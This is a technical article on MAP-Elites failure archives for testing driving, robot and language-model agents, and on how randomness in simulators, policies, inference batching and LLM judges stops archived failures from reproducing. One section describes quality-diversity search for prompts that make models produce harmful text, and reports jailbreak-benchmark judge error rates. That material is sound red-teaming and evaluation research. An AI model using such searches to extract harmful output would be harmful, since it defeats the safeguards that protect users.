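# Noisy behavior descriptors and the reproducibility of archived agent failures

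## How a failure archive works, and what it assumes about repeated runs

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that return a large collection of good solutions of different kinds, whereas ordinary optimization returns a single best one. Researchers first used it mainly to design robots and their movements, and later to test artificial agents such as driving systems, game players and robot assistants. In testing, the search looks for situations in which the agent fails and sorts them by what happened, so that an engineer gets many kinds of failure instead of many near-copies of one. The sorted collection is called a failure archive.

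An engineer using the archive expects an archived test to fail in the same way when it is rerun. But many simulators and agents are partly random, so a rerun may produce a milder failure, a different kind of failure, or none at all.

### Agents, policies, simulators and episodes

An agent is a program that acts in an environment to carry out a task. At each step it receives an observation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and picks an action, such as braking. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The simulator is software that stands in for the world. It uses the current state and the agent's action to compute the next state and a reward, which is a number that rates the step. The policy here is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward.

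Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such a task proceeds. Someone sets the world to a starting situation, the agent observes, decides and acts until it reaches a final state, and a check on that state decides whether the agent solved the task. One pass from start to finish is called an episode, or a run. The sum of the rewards in a run is the accumulated reward, and the check on the final state is the test oracle.

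The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state. The model therefore allows for chance. A simulator that always produces the same next state from a given state and action is the special case in which that next state has probability 1.

### MAP-Elites step by step

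The most widely used quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to give a six-legged robot a stock of gaits to try after an injury. Before the search begins, the user chooses a fitness, which is a score to maximize, and a descriptor, which is a few numbers that describe how a candidate behaved. For the robot, the fitness was walking speed, and the descriptor was six numbers, the share of time that each leg spent on the ground. The archive is the grid of cells made by dividing each descriptor axis into intervals. With five values per axis, the robot's archive had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells.

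The search generates a batch of random candidates, runs them and files them. After that, as Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out, it repeats a short loop:

1. Choose a parent by picking one of the occupied cells at random, each with equal probability, and copy the candidate in it.
2. Mutate the copy, that is, change it slightly at random.
3. Run the changed copy in the simulator.
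4. Measure its fitness and its descriptor from that run.
5. Find the cell that the descriptor points to. If the cell is empty, store the newcomer there. If it has an occupant, keep whichever of the two has the higher fitness and discard the other.

The survivor in each cell is its elite. Step 3 is unavoidable because nobody knows in advance which cell a candidate will land in. In the robot experiment, a gait was a list of 36 numbers, and nobody could tell from the list how long the left middle leg would touch the ground. Mouret and Clune point out that if one could choose cells directly, one could work through the grid cell by cell. Instead, the archive fills new cells because a mutated copy often lands in a different cell from its parent.

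This process takes many runs. Cully and colleagues ran the loop 40 million times, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer and yielded roughly 13,000 gaits. They ran each candidate only once. Ten runs each would have taken about twenty weeks, so there is a practical reason for using a single run.

### From good controllers to failures

In the robot experiment, the candidates were controllers, and the goal was to find good ones. Failure search uses the same loop, but the candidates are test cases, such as starting states or traffic scenarios, and the agent under test stays fixed. Fitness measures severity, so the "best" entry in a cell is the most severe outcome found there so far.

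Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, made this change for a robot arm that helps a person with a joystick reach for a bottle. The arm has to guess which bottle the person wants. Each test case specified the bottles' positions and five sideways disturbances in the simulated person's path. Severity was the time the arm took, up to a limit of ten seconds. In one version, the two descriptor axes were the distance between the bottles and the total size of the disturbances. Some failures were unsurprising, since a very erratic hand can lead the arm to the wrong bottle. More surprisingly, when one bottle stood closely behind the other, the arm stopped at the nearer one even when the person steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed entries from the archive and traced both kinds of failure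 to the implementation, in particular to a cost function that made the arm overconfident near an object. Their scenarios were deterministic, so a replay would always reproduce the failure. They left random scenarios to future work.

Mazouni and colleagues did the same for policies trained by reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little guidance, so they had the search minimize accumulated reward instead. In Lunar Lander, a standard task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the test case was the initial push on the craft. The descriptor was the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. With 5,000 tests, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failing test cases than random testing, and failures in 189% more cells. Low reward doesn't always mean failure, so the archive also held poor but successful landings, which they later filtered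 out with the oracle. They had fixed the simulator's randomness, so each test case had exactly one outcome.

Variety here means only variety along the chosen axes. In the same Lunar Lander experiments, the final states of the failed runs were up to 30% less spread out than under random testing. The case for seeking variety is still fairly good. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) used a search that rewarded both diversity and likely failure, without a MAP-Elites archive. It found up to 83% more distinct failures in a self-driving task, and up to 40% more in a parking task, than a tool designed only to maximize the number of failures.

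The choice of axes also determines how much chance can affect where a failure is filed. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, searched for positions in simulated football from which a strong trained team plays badly. They divided the pitch into 160 cells and filed each position by where the ball started. Because this descriptor is part of the test case, it stays the same on every rerun. They averaged severity over four repetitions, since the same shot may or may not go in. The descriptor records where the trouble began but little about what the team then did. Touchdown speed in Lunar Lander describes the agent's behavior much more fully, but it can be measured only after a run, and with the randomness switched on it could differ between runs.

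### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage, one of the two numbers usually used to summarize an archive, is the share of cells that hold an entry. Fontaine and Nikolaidis divide by all the cells in the grid, so 13,000 gaits in 15,625 cells give a coverage of about 83%. Mouret and Clune divide only by the cells that can be filled, since some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for a robot.

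The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, used as their main measure, adds up the best fitness in every cell and counts an empty cell as zero. Search methods such as MAP-Elites in effect try to solve

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_i \in \text{cell}_i$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the archive, $f_i$ the fitness of entry $i$, and $d_i$ its descriptor, which has to lie in the cell where the entry sits. The score makes sense only on a scale where fitness is never negative. Otherwise filling an empty cell could lower the total.

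The two measures can come apart. In one of the mazes that Pugh and colleagues used, the highest possible QD-score was 1,024,000. Most runs of plain MAP-Elites came close to it, but one scored only 421,000 with every cell full, because many of the cells held robots that had never left a dead end. The robot-arm experiment shows the opposite case. Its grid of bottle distance against disturbance had 2,500 cells, so the published averages also give a rough mean severity per filled cell:

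| Search method | Coverage | QD-score | Mean time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| CMA-ES, which hunts for the single worst case | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |

CMA-ES found the more severe scenarios on average, and MAP-Elites won on the total because it filled far more of the grid.

### When a rerun gives different numbers

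Coverage and QD-score both depend on the fitness and descriptor values recorded in the archive. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, state the assumption behind those records: each candidate has one fixed fitness and one fixed descriptor, so evaluating it again would give the same values. The assumption matters most in step 5 of the loop, where the search compares two scores, each from a single run, and never reruns the winner. If results vary at all between runs, one unusual run can put a test case in the wrong cell or let it win a cell by luck.

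Flageat and Cully therefore define an uncertain version of the problem. A candidate no longer has a fitness and a descriptor but a distribution of each, written $f \sim \mathcal{D}_f$ and $d \sim \mathcal{D}_d$, and every run draws one value from both. The goal becomes

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_{f_i \sim \mathcal{D}_{f_i}}[f_i] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{d_i \sim \mathcal{D}_{d_i}}[d_i] \in \text{cell}_i$$

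The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over infinitely many runs. An entry now counts for its average severity and belongs in the cell that contains its average descriptor. If neither varies between runs, the formula reduces to the earlier one. In practice, one can only estimate an expected value from repeated runs, which use simulator time that could have gone to new test cases.

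The definition treats fitness and descriptor separately, although both come from the same run and may well be correlated. For instance, a faster crash is likely to be worse. The definition also reduces each distribution to its mean, which is a good summary only when the values cluster around one center.

Most of the work on this problem concerns controllers. Flageat and Cully tested their methods on a robot arm, a six-legged robot and two simulated walking machines. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) used the same four tasks and added others in robot locomotion. Applying these results to failure archives is an inference. It is reasonable for the filing rule, which uses a fitness and a descriptor regardless of the type of candidate, so the errors it makes with noisy controllers should also occur with noisy test cases. The size of those errors is much less certain.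 In the arm and six-legged robot tasks, the noise was Gaussian, scattered around a single center, and the same for every candidate, whereas a test case on the edge of failure can end in two or three quite different ways. The aims also differ, because an unreliable gait is undesirable, while a failure that doesn't recur on every run may still be dangerous.

### A cut-in that sometimes ends in a crash

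An invented test case, scenario S, illustrates the definition. A driving agent is keeping to its lane when another car cuts in just ahead. The test case consists of the starting positions, the speeds and the moment of the cut-in. Cut-ins are common in this kind of testing. *Dynasto* (2026), a paper on finding failures in driving systems, uses two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets as an example of failures that look distinct in the raw data but are alike at a higher level. Impact speed is a natural axis for the archive, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts collisions by relative impact speed, point of impact and angle of impact.

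The simulator leaves part of scenario S to chance, and the agent collides in 30% of runs. Half of the collisions happen at about 4 m/s and half at about 12 m/s. The cells on the impact-speed axis are 2 m/s wide with edges at the odd numbers, so the slow collisions fall in the middle of the cell from 3 to 5 m/s and the fast ones in the middle of the cell from 11 to 13 m/s. The search files each collision under its impact speed, with the reward the agent lost as its fitness. It files nothing for a run without a collision, because that run has no impact speed. A single run of S therefore produces no entry with probability 0.70, and an entry in the slow cell or the fast cell with probability 0.15 each.

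The average impact speed over the collisions alone is 8 m/s, so the formal definition places S in the cell from 7 to 9, where none of its runs end. Counting the uneventful runs as impacts at 0 m/s lowers the average to 2.4 m/s, which places S in another cell that none of its runs reach. Some such convention is necessary whenever a run can lack a descriptor. Mazouni and colleagues, whose descriptor was the state of the spacecraft at first touchdown, used the last observed values when the craft flew out of view.

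## Where the randomness comes from: simulator, agent and judge

Scenario S ends in a collision in 30% of runs, so something must vary between runs even though the test case and the agent stay the same. The variation can come from the simulator, the agent, the other road users, or the program that labels the outcome. An engineer can reproduce some of these variations exactly but has little control over others.

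### Intended and unintended randomness

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026) distinguish between intended and unintended randomness. Programmers add intended randomness to make a simulation realistic. For example, a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, may lose some of its weaker returns, and the simulated drivers around the tested car may choose their actions from a probability distribution fitted to real traffic. This randomness comes from a random-number generator, which computes a list of random-looking numbers from one starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same list, so a second run with that seed loses the same lidar returns.

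Unintended randomness is a side effect of how the software and the computer work, and a seed usually doesn't affect it. It can come from bugs or from the game engine, the physics and graphics software that many driving simulators borrow from video games.

A seed also fails to make runs repeatable if part of the program doesn't use it. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that pedestrians in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, move randomly even when the seed is the same. If something already occupies a pedestrian's starting point, that pedestrian doesn't appear. Two runs of the same test case can therefore contain different numbers of pedestrians, and CARLA doesn't record how many appeared.

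### Why a game engine gives different answers

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that floating-point rounding, which people often blame for randomness, is repeatable on its own. The same program on the same machine, doing the same sums in the same order, makes the same errors every time. The order matters because floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle numbers that aren't whole, keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

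A game engine splits its work among threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side, and its results vary with the order in which those instructions run. The operating system assigns threads to processor cores from moment to moment, depending on what else the computer is doing, so this order can change between runs. Many games also set the length of each physics step to the time the previous frame took, so the steps are longer when the computer is busy. Scheduling events by the real clock instead of the simulated one has a similar effect.

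Chance and colleagues measured how much positions vary between runs in CARLA, a simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal. They left out the driving agent, sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction, and fixed the physics step at 0.05 seconds. They ran each of six scenes 1,000 times and computed the standard deviation of each car's and pedestrian's position across runs at each moment. They also ran other programs to keep the processor and graphics card up to 95% busy. The table gives the largest deviation in each scene.

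| Scene | Whole run, any load | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ cm | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ cm |

Collisions and heavy load caused nearly all of the variation. When a car hit the pedestrian, the second car, which was not involved in the collision, began to deviate about five seconds later. This affects the choice of descriptor, because impact speed is measured at contact, before the worst of the divergence, whereas a car's final position or the number of cars involved would reflect everything that happens afterwards. Load is a problem for failure search because the obvious way to get through thousands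 of test cases is to run many simulations at once, which increases the load.

Large deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, about 74% of 100-run batches would contain no deviating run (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A few reruns with identical results are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is deterministic.

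### How a tiny difference grows

Fifty-nine centimeters is enough to turn a near miss into a crash, and that experiment had no agent reacting to what happened. With an agent in the simulation, each action changes the world and the changed world determines the next observation. Engineers call this a closed loop. If $\delta_t$ is a small difference between two runs at step $t$, one pass around the loop multiplies it by some factor $g$:

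$$|\delta_{t+1}| \approx g\,|\delta_t|$$

The loop shrinks the difference if the factor is below 1, as when a lane-keeping agent steers back to the middle of the lane, and amplifies it if the factor is above 1. With $g = 1.1$, a value chosen only for illustration, and 20 steps per second, a difference of 10⁻¹² m reaches 1 m after about 290 steps, or 14.5 seconds.

In real driving the factor changes constantly, and much of the growth probably happens at a few decisive moments. In scenario S, the other car may be 2 cm closer in one run than in another, which may be just close enough to make the agent brake. From then on the two runs have little in common.

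### CARLA and MetaDrive, ten runs per scenario

Osikowicz and colleagues studied both the small differences and the changed outcomes. In CARLA, they used 220 scenarios from the Bench2Drive benchmark. Each is a route of about 150 m with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The agent was TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. They also tested MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, with randomly generated roads and a small driving network that comes with it.

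They recorded each run as a trace, $\langle o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_n, a_n \rangle$, in which observations $o$ and actions $a$ alternate. To compare two runs of a scenario, they took the cosine similarity of each pair of matching elements, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplied the results:

$$S(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \prod_{k=1}^{2n} \frac{\cos(e_k^1, e_k^2) + 1}{2}$$

Here $e_k^1$ and $e_k^2$ are the $k$-th elements of the two traces. Identical runs score 1. In CARLA the average score fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after 120 seconds.

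The 10% makes the two runs look less alike than they were, because a product of factors no greater than 1 can only go down, even if the runs stay equally close throughout. Twelve seconds at 20 steps per second contribute 480 factors, and 480 factors of 0.995 multiply to about 9%, so the typical pair of elements was still very similar. The measure can also miss differences, because cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. Half throttle and full throttle, with no braking or steering, count as the same action. The contrast between the simulators is still large, but Osikowicz and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the agents, sensors and scenarios differed.

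The paper identifies the source of the differences by finding the first element at which two traces differ. It defines the odd-numbered elements of a trace as observations, which come from the simulator, and the even-numbered ones as actions, which come from the agent. (The paper also states this rule the other way round, but its worked examples follow the definition.) All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them at one of the first three observations. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged: 58 (82%) at the first or second observation, nine at one of the agent's first two actions, and four at a later observation.

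Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the main cause is initialization, the process of setting up the scenario. That is plausible, but their method records only the first difference between two runs. It can't detect later sources of randomness, so fixing initialization might only reveal another. And where the first observation matched and the second didn't, the first moments of physics or traffic control could just as plausibly be the cause.

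Many of these differences never affect the result. A scenario was flaky if the counts of how often the agent broke each safety requirement differed across ten runs. In CARLA, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of the 96 produced three or more different sets of counts. The other 124 scenarios gave the same counts every time, even though their traces diverged. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

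A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky by this definition, even though the agent fails every time, so the 43.6% is not the share of failures that occur in only some runs. The definition also misses variation that matters for an archive. It treats collisions at 4 m/s and 12 m/s as the same result, but an archive with impact speed as an axis would put them in different cells.

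One of the flakiest CARLA scenarios, a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, produced six different results in ten runs. In one replay, the other car accelerates past the agent, cuts in and causes a severe collision that ends the drive. In another, the other car is still behind the agent when it changes lanes, the collision is milder, and the agent recovers and finishes the route. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight initial deviations in the other car's path determine which of these happens. The invented scenario S, with its slow and fast collisions, is therefore plausible.

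For each of the 96 flaky CARLA scenarios, the study also measured how much violations of each safety requirement varied, using the standard deviation of the number of violations over the ten runs. Failing to keep up with surrounding traffic varied most, with an average standard deviation of 0.47, followed by collisions with other vehicles, at 0.32. Both depend on how other cars behave. CARLA also has a known bug in its collision detection, which may explain part of the variation in collisions. All other requirements averaged below 0.1. A requirement that the agent almost never breaks will also show almost no variation, so these low figures don't fully support the study's conclusion that the requirements can be tested reliably. The three flaky MetaDrive scenarios varied most in collisions with the sidewalk, at 0.86, but three scenarios are too few to generalize from.

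An earlier, smaller study by the same team, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), used an older version of CARLA and 128 other scenarios. Of these, 31.3% were flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive. When the agent met a red car at one four-way junction, it got stuck in some runs, and in others it passed safely, hit the car, or hit both the car and a motorcyclist. The two studies support the view that the choice of simulator matters a great deal, but the rise from 31.3% to 43.6% doesn't show that CARLA got worse, because the scenarios differ. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) found that flaky results can also mislead the search.

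### Agents that act at random

The driving agents in these studies contributed little randomness, but many agents contribute a lot. A policy trained by reinforcement learning often gives a probability for each action, and the program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. This helps in training because the agent tries different actions. In testing, the engineer can keep the random choice or have the agent always take the most probable action. With the second option, the search cannot find failures that depend on an improbable action.

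Robot control has moved toward models that rely on randomness. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a short sequence of movements. Many such models use flow matching, in which the program draws a block of random numbers $\epsilon$ and the network gradually changes it into an action sequence that suits the scene. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) notes that if the procedure for these changes is deterministic, the initial noise is the only randomness left in the policy. The paper tried 300 different noise vectors, holding one constant throughout each run, on a robot that had to pass three rows of obstacles, and the robot took many different routes.

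One might expect such noise to cause only a slight tremor that averages out. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, show that it instead pushes the whole movement to one side. They approximate the good action sequences for a scene $c$ by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, where $\Sigma_c$ describes how strongly successive steps of the movement go together. Flow matching then produces

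$$y = \mu_c + \Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\epsilon$$

Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average of the noise over the $H$ steps of the movement. From the formula, Lee and colleagues derive that the expected sideways push is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{H}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\mathbf{1}\right)\bar\epsilon$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $H$ ones. The average $\bar\epsilon$ is rarely zero, since it has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. If the steps were independent and had unit variance, the bracket would equal 1 and the push would be small for a long movement. If the steps all moved together, the bracket would equal $\sqrt{H}$ and the push would have a standard deviation of 1 however long the movement was. Smooth movements are close to this second case, so the noise doesn't cancel.

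The prediction held up well in three current robot models, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Over 64 noise samples and 120 scenes, the cosine similarity between the average noise and the actual push was 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87. Lee and colleagues then trained models to react less to the noise and subtracted its average before each movement. Together, these changes raised the success rate of π0.5 on a real robot from 40% to 68%. The gain can't be credited to the subtraction alone, but it suggests that unlucky noise had caused many of the failures.

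A robot also draws fresh noise for each new stretch of movement, so noise keeps entering its closed loop. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows one task in which some noise vectors lead to success and others to failure. A single failed run may therefore reflect the draw more than the robot's ability. GR00T N1.7 is also one of the systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

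### Language models: sampling and batching

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program draws a token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of each token is. Two tokens with scores 2.0 and 1.9 have probabilities of about 52% and 48% at $T = 1$, and 73% and 27% at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 0$ the program always takes the token with the highest score, but the same question still often gets different answers.

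*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the operations a language model normally uses to produce text add numbers in a fixed order, so repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result. Many people had assumed that a graphics card's parallel processors finish in a random order and therefore add numbers in a random order.

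The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics card, split long sums differently for different batch sizes because this is faster. This changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the rounding. Usually that makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would give the same answers. But a single user can't see or control the other requests, so for that user the result is random.

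To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in Queens and 8 in New York City. The other differences arose later, because every token depends on all the tokens before it, just as an agent's actions in the closed loop depend on the state of the simulated world.

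The lab then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these kernels, up from 26. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described the same approach in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *LLM-42* (2026) aims for determinism by verifying tokens that the system has generated speculatively.

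*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes answers at temperature 0 that depend on whether a prompt is run alone or in a batch. An engineer who tests a model through a company's online service also cannot choose which kernels the service uses. Hardware matters even on one's own machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics cards can change a model's answers, so a failure from last year may not recur on a newer computer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes sampling, which a seed controls, from numerical differences, which require deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving.

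These effects are larger when a language model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two sets of tools, at temperature 0 and at the recommended temperature, with ten runs per setting. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in the overall score, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of it.

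Their figures also show how many individual tasks had mixed results. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The difference between the last two figures means that about 37% of the tasks would give both a success and a failure within five runs, which makes them flaky tests by the usual definition. The same calculation gives 27% for Devstral-2, a stronger model.

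An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Some aspects of behavior are more stable than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes runs that called the same tools in the same order and differed only in the values passed to those tools. An archive of such an agent's failures would be fairly stable if it sorted them by tool sequence rather than by those values.

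### Opponents with behavior of their own

Other players are part of the environment too, and their behavior may be random or may change over time. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) study games between two sides, such as a cat and a mouse. They define both fitness and descriptor as functions of the pair of players. A mouse that escapes along the wall from one cat may escape through the middle from another, so its strategy has no descriptor of its own.

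A test case in a failure archive is incomplete unless it specifies the opponent. If the search draws an opponent from a pool for each run, the descriptor varies even when the simulator and every player are deterministic. Recording which opponent took part removes this variation, unless the opponent itself chooses actions at random. An opponent that continues to learn is harder to handle, because the version that produced the failure may no longer exist. Anne and colleagues point out that a high score for one side may only mean that the other side was weak. A search that keeps the highest score in each cell will tend to keep such cases.

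### Judges that change their verdict

The descriptors so far have been measurements, such as impact speed, but language model failures often have nothing to measure. Researchers use quality-diversity search to find prompts that make a model produce harmful text, and Anne and colleagues list several such methods, including Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus. An archive of these prompts may have risk categories, such as fraud or violence, as an axis. When there are thousands of answers, another language model, called a judge, usually reads them and sorts them into these categories. It may also rate how severe each failure is. Both the tested model's answer to a prompt and the judge's verdict on a fixed answer can vary.

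Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, isolated the randomness that comes from the judge. He generated the answers once and had four judges assess the same answers ten times at temperature 0, with model versions fixed. His main measure, the flip rate, is the chance that two runs of a judge disagree about the same item. When choosing the better of two answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on one set of questions and 5.3% on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of only 0.13% on the first set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 5 to 10%.

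The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of items. Among items on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts varied at all, the flip rate was about 40%, roughly what results when two or three of ten verdicts differ from the rest. Dividing 4.9% by 40% suggests that verdicts varied on about one item in eight. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern at temperature 1. The judges' verdicts never changed on many of its 29 tasks, but one judge had a flip rate of 56% on one reasoning task, about what coin tosses would produce.

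Ayyagari found that this noise hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall ranking of models, because errors on single items average out over hundreds of questions. Errors don't average out this way in an archive, because each entry's cell depends on its own verdict. Doubtful cases near the border between two categories are the most likely to change cells.

Newer judges also give inconsistent verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared single verdicts with the majority verdict over repeated runs. On two test sets, the single verdict differed from the majority in 1.1% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3.5% for GPT-5.4, and up to 8.1% for GLM-5. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that language-model judges changed 4.0 to 8.6% of their safety verdicts when given the same cases again, while the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3 changed none on the task where its consistency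 was checked. Most of these studies asked for a choice between two answers or a verdict of safe or unsafe. Sorting an answer into one of ten risk categories may well be harder to do consistently, since there are more category boundaries an answer can fall near.

A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on one test set, matching its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time, but it changed 19% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests whether disguised requests can get harmful answers out of a model. Measured against reference labels, its panel of judges passed 16.4% of the hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Rerunning such a panel on the same answers would mostly repeat these errors, so the archive would look reproducible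 while holding many entries that aren't failures.

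## How noise files failures in the wrong cell and favors lucky runs

Variation between runs, whatever its source, can put a test case in the wrong cell or let it win a cell by luck. The rate of misfiling depends mainly on the size of the noise relative to the width of a cell, and one can calculate it for simple kinds of noise.

### How often one run lands in the right cell

Along one axis of the archive, measured in cell widths, a test case's true position is its average over many runs. This position is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell. A single run gives the true position plus a Gaussian error $\epsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$.

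An error of 0.3 to the right moves the test case out of its cell only if the true position was in the rightmost 0.3 of the cell, which has probability 0.3. In general, an error of size $|\epsilon|$ below 1 leaves the test case in its cell with probability $1 - |\epsilon|$, and a larger error always moves it out. Averaging over all possible errors gives the probability that one run lands in the right cell:

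$$P(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1-|\epsilon|)\big] = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2}}\right) - s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(1 - e^{-1/(2s^2)}\right)$$

The first term, which uses the error function erf, is the probability that the error is smaller than one cell width. The second term subtracts the probability that a smaller error still crosses an edge. With two axes whose errors are independent and equally large, the probability of crossing no edge is $P(s)^2$.

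| Noise $s$, in cell widths | Right cell, one axis | Right cell, two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A finer grid therefore puts more test cases in the wrong cell. Doubling the number of cells per axis doubles $s$, so noise that left 64% of test cases in the right cell may now leave only 37% there. Position within the cell matters too. At $s = 0.25$ on one axis, a test case at the center of its cell lands in that cell in 95% of runs, while one on an edge does so in only about half.

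Experiments with controllers roughly agree with these figures. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added Gaussian noise to three standard tasks. Plain MAP-Elites, with one run per candidate, placed fewer than 20% of its elites in the correct cell. One task had a grid of 10,000 cells and descriptor noise of 0.01. If the axes run from 0 to 1 and 0.01 is the standard deviation, that equals the width of one cell, and the formula gives 14% placed correctly.

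In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) measured the probability directly by rerunning each archived controller 1,024 times and counting how many runs landed in the cell that contained its average descriptor. For a simulated robot arm with noise of about a third of a cell width, again on axes from 0 to 1, the formula gives 55%, and their published MAP-Elites scores imply an average of at most about 63%. For a two-legged walking robot, the scores imply at most about 6%. Only that robot's starting joint positions and velocities varied, but its movement amplified those small differences.

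### Why keeping the best makes matters worse

The formula applies to a test case picked at random, but an archive holds the winners of many comparisons. If $n$ test cases with the same true severity compete for a cell and each score contains Gaussian noise, the highest score exceeds the true severity on average by about 1.5 standard deviations for $n = 10$ and about 2.5 for $n = 100$. The winner is a lucky elite, an entry that the search keeps because a single unrepresentative run made it look better or more novel than it is.

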